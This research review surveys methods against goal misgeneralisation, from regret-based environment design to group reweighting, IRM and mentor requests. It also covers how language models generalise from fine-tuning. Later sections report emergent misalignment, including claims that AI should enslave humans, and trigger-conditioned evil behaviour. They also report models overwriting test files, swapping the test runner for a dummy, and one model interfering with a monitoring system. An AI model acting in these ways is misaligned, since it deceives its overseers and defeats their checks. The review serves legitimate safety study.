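In further experiments, the last of the 12 edits could move the cheese anywhere in the maze, or choose at random whether keys or chests would be scarce. With either regret estimate, ACCEL then found distinguishing levels and filled its buffer with them even at α = 0, when the original training distribution contained none. This version could prevent goal misgeneralisation in that setting.

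In another version, each edited level became a distinguishing level with probability α and an ordinary level otherwise. This version did worse than the one in the main experiments. It could create new distinguishing levels, but editing one usually turned it back into an ordinary level, so they could not multiply.

People can use the method without knowing the proxy, but the edits must be able to break the link between the proxy and the reward. Whoever wrote the edits had to let the cheese move, but did not have to suspect that the agent would head for the corner. It is probably safest to let the edits change everything the simulator can, while checking that the reward stays correct.

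### Better regret estimates

Poor regret estimates affect the whole field. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls them a fundamental challenge because the generator may concentrate on levels where the agent does badly by chance, or overlook informative ones. An older solution is to train a second agent, the antagonist, and estimate regret as how much better it does than the first. According to *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this can leave the antagonist with nothing to learn from, which makes the estimate poor. Training a separate agent to solve each level is more accurate but takes so much computation that the program can check far fewer levels.

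*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how much better an agent could have done on a level, using more than the final reward. Many agents have a value function, a part of the network that predicts future reward from the current situation. Suppose it predicts 0.3 at the start of a level and 0.9 when the agent stands at a locked door with the key, but the agent then wanders off and earns nothing. In its simplest form, the new estimate subtracts 0.3 from 0.9 and treats the result as a sign that the agent could have done at least 0.6 better. A level can therefore score highly even if the agent seldom succeeds in it.

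The new estimate was tested in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal. In most randomly generated mazes, the agent can ignore the key and walk straight to the goal, so a policy that never picks up keys scores well. On test mazes that required the key, PLR did extremely badly with either of two common older estimates, one based on the best reward so far. With the new estimate, it did better than any other existing method.

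Drawing random levels became less useful as the mazes grew, so Mead and colleagues also trained a generator that builds each maze piece by piece as the agent explores it. This makes it easier to learn which pieces cause difficulty. On mazes of 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 squares, the generator did much better than PLR and ACCEL, even when those also used the new estimate, but training took about four times as long.

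These experiments measured skill and did not test which of two goals an agent pursues. The new estimate may also fail to flag levels that expose a proxy goal. A value function can be too optimistic about an unsolvable level, so the researchers set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. A mouse that always runs to the corner never solves a level with the cheese elsewhere, so those levels would score zero too.

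Learnability, another popular measure, has the same problem. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts in which the agent succeeds, so it is highest at p = ½ and zero at p = 0. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses learnability because common regret estimates match it poorly. Learnability may work well for teaching skills, but it gives no weight to a distinguishing case that a proxy-following agent always fails. All these measures rely on the agent's occasional accidental successes, which become rarer as it follows the proxy more consistently.

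### Learned world models as generators

Many tasks have no simulator whose levels a program can rearrange. A possible substitute is a world model, a network that learns from recorded data to predict what happens next and can then generate imagined situations. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely inside such a model and used environment design to choose among the imagined worlds. The agents did well in environments they had not trained on, although the world model had learned from a narrower set of data. Mead and colleagues suggest training the world model itself to generate high-regret experiences.

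The data used to train the world model could limit which proxies it helps find. If every recording shows the cheese in the corner, the model may never generate a scene with the cheese elsewhere, or may wrongly predict what happens in one.

The search can also exploit the model's weaknesses. *PROWL* (2026) used a regret-driven search to find situations that a world model predicts badly, so that further training could correct them. When the search was too loosely constrained, it mostly produced large errors by thrashing the camera about. These cases had high estimated regret, but training on them did little to improve predictions in other situations. *PROWL* ran each setting only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

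*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) applies the idea to vehicle motion planning. A learned world model generates difficult traffic situations, and regret is how much worse the planner does in them than a fixed reference planner. This definition doesn't require knowing the best possible plan, but if the reference planner follows the same proxy, both do equally badly and the measured regret is close to zero.

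### Language-model agents

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also applies regret-based design to language models. A single model writes training environments, as short computer programs, and learns to solve them. For each environment, the model also writes a hint, which may give a strategy but not the answer. The estimated regret is the model's average reward over 16 attempts with the hint minus its average over 16 attempts without it. In one generated task, the hint raised the average reward from 0 to 1, so the estimated regret was 1. In another, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, so the estimated regret was 0.35.

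Unlike the best reward so far, this estimate does not require the model to succeed by accident. If a model always fails because it pursues the wrong target, a hint that points to the right one could reveal the failure. But a model that has misunderstood its task may write a hint with the same misunderstanding. Hints can also hurt performance. The two smaller models in the study, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did worse with hints than without them for long stretches, which made their estimated regret negative.

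The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from an average of 50.2 to 58.3 on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. Training on the best fixed collection of environments raised the average to 53.0. Regret accounts for only part of the gain, because 60% of the designer's reward came from a separate term that favoured environments the model solved about half the time. When the researchers replaced this mixed reward with one that used no hints or regret, the average still reached 55.9.

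SPADE measured capability and did not test whether the method prevents a model from learning an unintended target. The term for moderate difficulty might even work against this use, since it gives less reward for environments that the model always fails. The assumption that the reward is correct is also harder to check than in a maze, because the model writes the reward code for every environment. A trainer who wanted to use the method to keep a model from learning proxies would need to read that code, starting with the high-regret environments, where an error would affect training most.

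## What to do when such cases are unlabelled or missing

Domain randomisation and regret-based search need a program that can generate new situations and assign the correct rewards in them. A team training a classifier on an archive of X-rays has no such program. A few of the scans may be distinguishing cases, such as healthy lungs from a hospital where most patients have pneumonia, but nobody has marked them. In other projects, the training data contain no distinguishing cases.

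Either way, the trainer needs information from outside the training data. Even when there are a few distinguishing cases, the data do not show whether these exceptions to the proxy are informative or mislabelled.

### Reweighting by known groups

In the Waterbirds training set, 240 of the 4,795 images show a bird against the wrong background, so α is 5%. Each combination of bird type and background is a group. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the network does worst. Fazla and Hashemi trained a network in the ordinary way, except that they gave both bird types equal weight. It got 98.0% of test images right on average but only 81.2% in its worst group.

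Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a standard remedy since 2020, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Training looks for the network f that achieves

min over f of max over g of L_g(f),

where L_g(f) is the average loss in group g. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.05 on birds with matching backgrounds and 0.90 on the rest, while another has a loss of 0.10 on both. With α at 5%, the first network averages about 0.09, so ordinary training prefers it. Group DRO prefers the second, whose worst loss is 0.10. In practice, the algorithm learns from every group at each step but gives more weight to groups where the loss has been high.

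Group DRO's published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4%, with an average of 93.5%. Most of this gain seems to come from knowing which group each image belongs to, regardless of the training objective. When Fazla and Hashemi weighted each image by the inverse of its group's size, the worst group reached 90.0% and the average was 98.2%. In their test on coloured digits, where only 0.5% of the examples break the link between digit and colour, inverse weighting raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 81.5%, while group DRO reached only 58.7%. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain one weakness of group DRO in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. A large network can memorise the few examples in a small group, so their training loss falls even though the network still uses the shortcut on new images.

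Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, so someone has to know the proxy and mark it. Delzer and Bender found that this often makes such methods impractical, because marking by hand takes too much work and automatic tools work poorly when one group is very small. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that groups shrink as the number of proxies grows. Two labels and five yes-or-no proxy features make 64 groups, and many would be nearly empty.

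### Training again on the first model's errors

Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, does not need group labels for the training set:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network from scratch, multiplying the loss on the listed examples by a weight λ greater than 1.

If the first network relies on the shortcut, many of its errors should be distinguishing cases. If α is 5% and the list contains exactly the distinguishing cases, λ = 19 would give them the same total weight as all the other examples together.

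The method reaches 86.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Fazla and Hashemi's comparison and 83.8% in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). Both figures are well below group DRO's, which suggests that the list of errors is an imperfect substitute for group labels.

The list can be wrong in two ways. If the first network trains for too long, it may memorise the distinguishing cases and make no errors on them, so the list misses them. Mislabelled examples are also likely to end up on the list and count more than before. For the second problem, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes KNN-RAD, which corrects suspect labels by comparing examples with their nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation.

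Just Train Twice also needs group labels for a small validation set, which the trainer uses to choose settings such as λ. If that set contains only ten distinguishing cases, one image changes the accuracy on them by ten percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage made the choice of settings unreliable. Published results often come from experiments whose validation sets have plenty of examples from every group, which avoids the problem.

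### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, from 2022, is based on the idea that an ordinary network learns both the intended feature and the shortcut, but its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. The trainer freezes all the other layers and retrains the last one on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. This takes little compute, and the published accuracy on Waterbirds is 92.1% for the worst group and 96.7% on average.

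Later work found that retraining the last layer gave some improvement even when the held-out data were not balanced by group, which raised the hope that retraining alone might remove a shortcut. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training data and the held-out data. Retraining gave a clear improvement only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data.

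Some methods improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label and γ is a setting. Suppose γ = 4, the two classes are equally common, and p is 0.95 on ordinary examples and 0.10 on distinguishing cases. Each distinguishing case then counts 30 times as much as an ordinary example, so if distinguishing cases make up 5% of the data, they carry 61% of the weight. Hill and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly because of this hidden balancing.

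The Waterbirds result for deep feature reweighting probably overstates what a trainer can expect from a fixed archive. The benchmark's validation data are better balanced than its training data, so retraining on them adds distinguishing cases. If α were 5%, someone would have to mark about 1,000 random images from the archive to find 50 such cases, and about 10,000 if α were 0.5%.

### Memorisation-guided selection

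In June 2026, Fazla and Hashemi published a method that selects a small part of the training data and then trains an ordinary network on it. It needs no group labels:

1. Train a first network for a tenth of the usual time, and after each pass through the data give more weight to the examples it finds easiest. This strengthens its reliance on the shortcut.
2. Freeze that network and train a second one whose predictions are added to those of the first. The second gains little by relearning the shortcut, so it tends to learn the intended feature.
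3. Average each example's loss over training, separately for the two networks. A high average in the first network suggests that the shortcut fails on that example. A high average in the second suggests that the intended feature is hard to recognise.
4. Select the examples on which the shortcut seems to fail, and fill the remaining places from the others, using the second score.

The average loss can substitute for an example's memorisation score, which is how much training on the example raises a network's chance of classifying it correctly. The average loss takes less compute, because computing the score exactly would require retraining the network once for every example.

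The table gives accuracies in percent for ordinary training on all the data and for ordinary training on the selected 10%.

| Dataset | Worst group, all data | Worst group, selected 10% | Average, all data | Average, selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 91.8 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 73.2 | 79.4 | 87.3 | 85.0 |
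| UrbanCars-B (cars on city or country backgrounds) | 66.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.9 |

The selection matters, since a random 10% of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.2%. A tenth of that dataset is about 480 images, so if the method finds all 240 distinguishing cases, it raises α from 5% to about 50%. Using group labels to select all the distinguishing cases, and filling the remaining places at random, gave 92.7%, so the method did almost as well on Waterbirds without labels. It raised worst-group accuracy there but lowered average accuracy by about five points.

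The smaller dataset did not shorten training, because Fazla and Hashemi made ten times as many passes through it. The trainer also has to choose what share of the data to select. Selecting 40% gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on Waterbirds and 75.8% on the digits. Selecting 10% gave better results, but a trainer without group labels could not have known that.

Instead of using labels, the method assumes that the network learns the proxy before the intended feature. This is often true, but it depends on how strong the two features are and how often the proxy fails. If the intended feature is easier to learn, the first network's high-loss examples are more likely to be blurred or mislabelled, and concentrating on them could do harm. A trainer can check by looking at a sample of the selected examples, which takes much less work than labelling the whole dataset.

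### Invariant risk minimisation

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which requires a different kind of extra information. Each example must be labelled with the environment it came from, such as the hospital that took an X-ray. IRM looks for features from which the same classifier makes the best possible predictions in every environment.

Suppose a picture's colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, while its shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Ordinary training favours colour because it is more accurate. But what colour implies about the label differs between the environments. If both labels are equally common, the odds that a red picture is a "yes" are 9 to 1 in the first and 4 to 1 in the second. The odds based on shape are 3 to 1 in both, so invariant risk minimization (IRM) should produce a model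 that relies on shape.

Finding such features exactly is hard, so most researchers use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes a multiplier w on the network's output at 1 and minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ + λ(dRₑ/dw)²],

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if making the network's predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any environment. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve this invariance and can still rely on spurious features. Its own remedy applies the penalty across a wider range of simulated environments.

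Exact optimisation would not always help either. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in both environments, it would be invariant too, and more accurate than shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the method works only if the environments vary the right features. Environment labels are often easy to obtain, since most archives record where and when the data were collected, but it is harder to know whether the proxy's reliability varies between those environments.

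The results of IRM and related methods have been disappointing. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that methods for generalising to new conditions hardly beat ordinary training on images. Delzer and Bender likewise describe mixed results from independent benchmarks, in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the best of these methods. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that data coverage and equal effort in tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. A fair test of IRM therefore compares it with an ordinary network tuned just as carefully.

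### Making distinguishing cases out of existing images

If α is 0, group DRO and deep feature reweighting cannot run, because some groups are empty. Just Train Twice can run, but the first network's errors contain no information about the proxy.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, one of the methods in Delzer and Bender's comparison, creates the missing cases. An image generator makes the smallest realistic change that reverses the trained network's answer for a picture, and an expert labels the result. Suppose the original picture shows a land bird on grass, and the network calls the bird in the changed picture a water bird. If the generator turned the bird itself into a water bird, the network was using the right feature. If it only replaced the grass with water, the expert still labels the bird a land bird, and the picture is added to the training set as a distinguishing case.

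Delzer and Bender found this the most consistently effective method they tested, but Bender helped develop it, so confirmation by another group would be useful. The expert does not need to know the proxy in advance, since the edited pictures reveal it, but may have to label thousands of pictures. In experiments, a model already free of the shortcut can take the expert's place, but a trainer with the original problem would not have such a model. The generator must also be able to draw a land bird on water, and one trained only on the same archive may do this poorly.

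### Learning several reward hypotheses

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that nobody could reward the CoinRun agent in levels with randomly placed coins, but that it could look at them. Their agent had these extra steps after ordinary training:

1. It explored 50 of these levels, moving mostly right, and recorded what it saw without receiving any reward.
2. An algorithm compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training, and produced two reward functions that both fitted the training data. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin.
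3. A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each function and chose the right one.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

On 50,000 test levels, this agent got the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A policy that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got it 55.5% of the time, so most of the standard agent's successes were probably accidental. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a cautious version that aimed for the average of the two rewards, which needed no human choice and got the coin 65.4% of the time.

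The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard to check. But earlier research on image classifiers used the same principle, training several predictors to agree on the labelled data and disagree as much as possible on unlabelled new data. In the example with circles and squares, one predictor might answer "yes" to a red square and another "no". A person who labels that picture rules out one of them.

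The example also shows how many labels a person may have to supply. The four training pictures left four possible rules, and labels for a red square and a blue circle are enough to identify one. With three features that always vary together, 64 rules remain, and identifying one takes six labels. A single choice was enough in CoinRun because the algorithm had already reduced the possibilities to two, one of which happened to be right.

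Unlabelled recordings from deployment are often available, and choosing between two images takes seconds. The larger risk is that neither hypothesis is correct. The researchers also did not report how often an agent rewarded for randomly placed coins would have succeeded, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remained.

### Asking an expert for help

An agent could instead ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun with 1,000 levels. Whenever the agent asked, an expert policy chose its next action.

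With the first set of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take, for example when its most likely action had a lower probability than usual in training. All of these methods did better than never asking, but the agent rarely asked when it reached a coin partway along the level. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program trained to recognise unusual observations. It did better than the methods based on uncertain actions, especially when it used the agent's internal representation instead of the raw image. But asking for advice at random moments did about as well as the best detector and clearly better than those earlier methods. Random requests also come early in a level, when advice can still change the outcome.

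To see whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. A controller given the raw image asked in 11.4% of the moments when the coin was visible and never when it was not. One given only the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was visible (6.1%), and mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent did not represent the coin at all. This may not be true of every agent trained this way, since coins may have slightly influenced Langosco and colleagues' agent. Still, an agent cannot detect that something is in the wrong place if training gave it no reason to represent that thing.

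Both controllers did much better than every other method, but they had trained on the situations that are supposed to be unavailable. The expert had too, since it learned from levels with randomly placed coins. In practice the expert would have to be a person, whose time costs money, and the experiments did not penalize the agent for asking for help. If an expert is available, a trainer should compare any method for deciding when to ask with random requests at the same rate.

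### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model both to criticise a policy and to help correct it in the game with the mouse and the cheese. They trained the mouse for two-thirds of the usual 75 million steps, with the cheese in a region around the top right corner. They then showed GPT-4 some of the mouse's routes and asked how it might fail elsewhere. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4's answer included the fault that the mouse could not tell the cheese from its location. GPT-4 also listed other possible faults, so a person still had to decide which to pursue.

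The researchers next ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and recorded 158 attempts. They had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of these attempts, showing it each pair in both orders because it tended to choose the second attempt. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to provide the reward for the rest of the mouse's training in the original mazes.

The researchers tried placing the cheese within regions of ten different sizes. The new reward improved performance in unfamiliar mazes for seven of them, most of all at size 4. It made no clear difference for the other three, including size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner and α was 0. The reward model had learned to penalise running to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but the mouse never met that situation during the rest of its training. The method therefore strengthened the signal from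 distinguishing cases already in training, but did not make up for their absence.

GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, but it correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some evidence that a model can supervise a task it cannot do. But the researchers supplied the most important information by stating in the prompt that the goal was to reach the cheese. The method also needed mazes with the cheese in new places. In a game, anyone who can build those mazes can usually compute the reward in them too, so training on them directly would be simpler. Feedback from a language model makes more sense when a person can describe the goal but no program can score it.

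Language models can also supply missing information in other ways. *$A^2$* (2026) describes Roboshot, an image-classification method in which a language model reads a description of the task and lists helpful and misleading features. The method then strengthens the helpful features in the network's representation of an image and suppresses the misleading ones. In reinforcement learning, the later work covered here tends to create the missing cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a regret-based search to do this, while in SPADE a language model writes environments for itself.

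### Which method suits which situation

| Situation | Method to try first | What the trainer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy is known and marked throughout the training data | Weight examples by the inverse of group size, then compare with group DRO | Group labels for every example |
| Someone can mark the proxy in a few hundred held-out examples | Retrain the last layer on a balanced set | Group labels for those examples, with enough from the smallest group |
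| There are distinguishing cases, but nobody has marked them | Memorisation-guided selection | Reliable class labels and good reason to think the network learns the proxy first |
| The data come from several sources, and the proxy is more reliable in some than in others | IRM, alongside an equally well-tuned ordinary network | The source of each example |
| An image dataset has no distinguishing cases | Edited images labelled by an expert | The expert's time and a capable image generator |
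| An agent can observe the new conditions, but nobody can reward it there | Several reward hypotheses | Unlabelled recordings and a person's choice between hypotheses |
| The new conditions are unknown until the system is in use | Requests for help, some of them at random | An expert on call, and a task in which late advice is still useful |
| Training has some distinguishing cases, and the goal is easier to describe than to score | Preferences from a language model | A written goal, recorded attempts in new situations, and a check on the model's judgements |

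## What a language model's earlier training makes it likely to learn

A network trained from scratch starts with inductive biases that come mostly from its design. A language model starts fine-tuning with far more specific biases, because it has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text. The next sentence of a legal brief, a diary or a villain's speech depends on what the writer or speaker knows and wants, so a model that represents those things predicts better. By the end of pretraining, it has concepts of honesty, carelessness and malice, and of many kinds of character.

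During fine-tuning, a language model can use concepts from its earlier training without having to learn them first. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains a few thousand answers that a malicious assistant might give. The model could learn a narrow rule for that kind of question, or it could shift towards a malicious character that it can already represent. In the compression account, the shift takes few extra bits to describe because most of the description is already in the network. A small dataset can therefore change the model's answers to unrelated questions.

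### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. One answer copies a file and then lets anybody modify the copy. After this training, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. The effect was weaker in the open models they tested.

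Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. Every example here was a coding request, so "write insecure code" and "be malicious" fitted the data about equally well, and α was 0. When the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a security class, the effect almost disappeared, although the code was the same. The code itself seems to have mattered less than what it implied about the assistant, an idea that inoculation prompting later used.

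Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, treat character as a hidden variable, a single internal disposition that affects a model's answers on every topic. If fine-tuning changes that variable, behaviour should change across all topics at once.

To test this, they had a model answer users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil character. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers and, for comparison, on advice that was merely incorrect. The evil answers produced much stronger misalignment, which carried over to other topics, while the incorrect advice produced almost none. The evil answers also barely changed scores on a general knowledge test, whereas the incorrect advice lowered them, so a loss of ability cannot explain the misalignment.

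Only the evil answers contained open malice, so the result may partly show that more malicious data make a more malicious model. The near-zero figure for incorrect advice also seems to conflict with earlier experiments, in which bad advice on one subject was enough to cause broad misalignment. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts.

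In another experiment, 500 of the questions began with a trigger word and had evil answers, while 500 without the trigger had ordinary answers. The trained models mostly behaved well unless the trigger appeared. Even if character is a single variable, its effect on behaviour can depend on the prompt.

It is also hard to predict from this account which associations a dataset will activate. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 one-line answers each. One copy learned to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and the other to name teams from the South. Terry predicted that the coastal copy would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Their answers to nine political questions, chosen in advance, changed a good deal, but mostly in similar ways. Both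 copies became more favourable to gun rights and to abortion.

Perhaps the models had only learned to state opinions, which the original model usually declined to do. They had also become less coherent, so some of the change may be noise. Either way, the forecast made by asking what sort of person would write the training examples was wrong.

### Cheating without wider misalignment

A 2026 experiment with reinforcement learning alone produced almost no emergent misalignment. The researchers trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding tasks whose tests a model could cheat. Both models found loopholes without being told about them, and they overwrote test files or read the expected answers and printed them. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning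 before cheating.

The cheating carried over only partly to new tasks. Both models attempted to cheat on these tasks more often than they had before training, and they sometimes used tricks that had not come up in training. But they often stopped after the first trick they tried. In one maze task, the model could have found the file containing the reward function, but it rarely looked.

Wider misalignment hardly appeared. Scores stayed near zero on six behavioural tests, including tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The only exception was Kimi, which sometimes interfered with a monitoring system, as it had before training.

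Supervised fine-tuning of the kind Betley and colleagues used made both models misaligned, so the difference probably lies in the training rather than in the models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce text it didn't write, and changing character is one way to make that text more likely. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own outputs, which start out in its usual character. Because the tricks varied, the models may also have learned a collection of techniques rather than a new character.

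Another possible explanation is what the models had read. Anthropic researchers had earlier found broad misalignment after reinforcement learning on tasks that allowed cheating, but in their main setup the model had first trained on documents describing the cheats. Such documents might link cheating with a bad character. They can't be necessary, though, since the researchers also saw misalignment when only a prompt described the cheats.

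The negative result has weaknesses too. Nearly all the tasks involved software, Kimi was hard to train, and a longer run might have ended differently. But several people in the field have mentioned unpublished attempts that also failed to produce misalignment this way, so the published successes may make it seem more common than it is.

### Policy selection

Reinforcement learning may often work by choosing among behaviours that a model already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, turn this into a simple mathematical model. Suppose a language model behaves like a weighted mixture of N policies:

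π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and wᵢ is the weight of policy i. The policies are conditional, which means that each may behave one way on one kind of prompt and quite differently on another. Training changes the weights and leaves the policies themselves alone.

The weights come from adjustable scores ηᵢ through the softmax function, wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ), which keeps them positive and makes them add up to 1. Let rᵢ be the average training reward of policy i, and r̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. Gradient ascent on r̄ then changes each score at the rate

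dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Training raises the scores of policies that earn more reward than average and lowers the scores of the others. If a policy has a tiny weight, its score barely changes, because the model seldom follows that policy and so learns little about it.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two things about these dynamics, provided the policies do not all earn the same reward:

- **Concentration.** The weight of every policy that earns less than the best one tends to zero.
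- **Amplification.** If two policies both earn the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps rising.

Amplification follows from the equation for the scores. If policies i and j both earn the highest reward r*, log(wᵢ/wⱼ) changes at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − r̄). This rate is positive whenever wᵢ > wⱼ and policies with lower rewards still have some weight.

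Suppose a model starts with 30% of its weight on a proxy, 20% on the intended target and 50% on a policy that earns nothing. The proxy and the intended target both earn full reward, so α is 0. By the time the useless policy has fallen to 1%, the equations put the proxy at about 82% and the intended target at about 17%. The proxy's lead has grown from 3:2 to nearly 5:1, even though both earn the same reward. Under these equations, reinforcement learning keeps enlarging a preference from earlier training.

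If the training data includes cases that distinguish the intended target from the proxy, the weight is guaranteed to concentrate on the intended target eventually, however far behind it starts, but this may take a long time. With only two policies, the logarithm of their weight ratio changes at the rate 2w₁w₂(r₁ − r₂). An intended policy that starts with 1% of the weight gains on the proxy about 25 times more slowly at first than one that starts with half.

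### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether a real network could behave like this using Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. They put a label, either A or B, before each multiple-choice science question and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each gives their name first, so it is easy to count how often the model follows each policy. After this stage, the model gave each name about half the time.

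Next they applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A, but fell from 0.40 to 0 on identical questions under label B, because Alice refuses those. The drop can't be due to lost knowledge, since the questions were the same and the original Gemma model scored about 0.65. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob and refused the questions labelled A.

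Alice's share went from a half to nearly all, but accuracy under label A did not double. This is because the researchers measured accuracy by always taking the model's most likely answer, which exaggerates small imbalances between the two characters. In a preliminary check that sampled answers according to their probabilities, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

The method also works with more policies. In a test with six labels and twenty policies, each policy answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training on A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under exactly those labels. Accuracy rose to about 60% on the trained labels and fell to zero on the rest.

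Another version imitated a developer who keeps updating a model on recent tasks. The labels were years, and each policy answered up to a cutoff year and refused after it. Training on 2025 moved most of the weight to the policy with a 2025 cutoff, and further training on 2026 moved it to the policy with a 2026 cutoff. Each update fixed the latest failure but didn't help with the following year. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout because no policy in the mixture answered questions from that year.

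The researchers built these mixtures by hand, using explicit labels and characters that identify themselves, and they say that natural failures may not look much like this. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can select a policy whose behaviour gets much worse outside the training distribution, but not that ordinary pretrained models contain such neatly separated policies.

### What reinforcement learning can strengthen

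The starting weights matter in a second line of work as well. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, has a model answer the same question several times and strengthens the answers that score better than the group's average. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, analyse the usual objective, which rewards correct answers and penalises moving away from the base model. If Q is the base model's chance of answering a question correctly, the best possible policy under this objective answers correctly with probability

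Qa/(1 − Q + Qa), where a = exp(1/β)

and β is the strength of the penalty. With a = 100, a starting chance of 1% becomes about 50%, one in a million becomes about one in ten thousand, and zero stays at zero.

They then trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly what pretraining contained. The tasks involved rewriting short strings of characters in one or more steps. Models that had seen only one-step and two-step problems in pretraining scored 0% on three-step problems, even after reinforcement learning. When pretraining included some three-step problems, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on them by 8 to 39 percentage points, with larger gains when they made up a larger share of the pretraining data.

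Similarly, models that had practised two operations separately could not perform one after the other, and reinforcement learning did not help. When just 2.5% of pretraining consisted of such combinations, the base model got 75% right before any reinforcement learning, which could then add a little more. Training also transferred best between closely related tasks. Practice on two-step problems improved performance on three-step problems, but practice on one-step problems did not.

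Results from larger models are consistent with this, but less conclusive because the models' pretraining data are not fully known. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 31.2% on a mathematics test and by only 5.2% on a test about drugs. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 1.4% on the mathematics test and 16.7% on the drug test.

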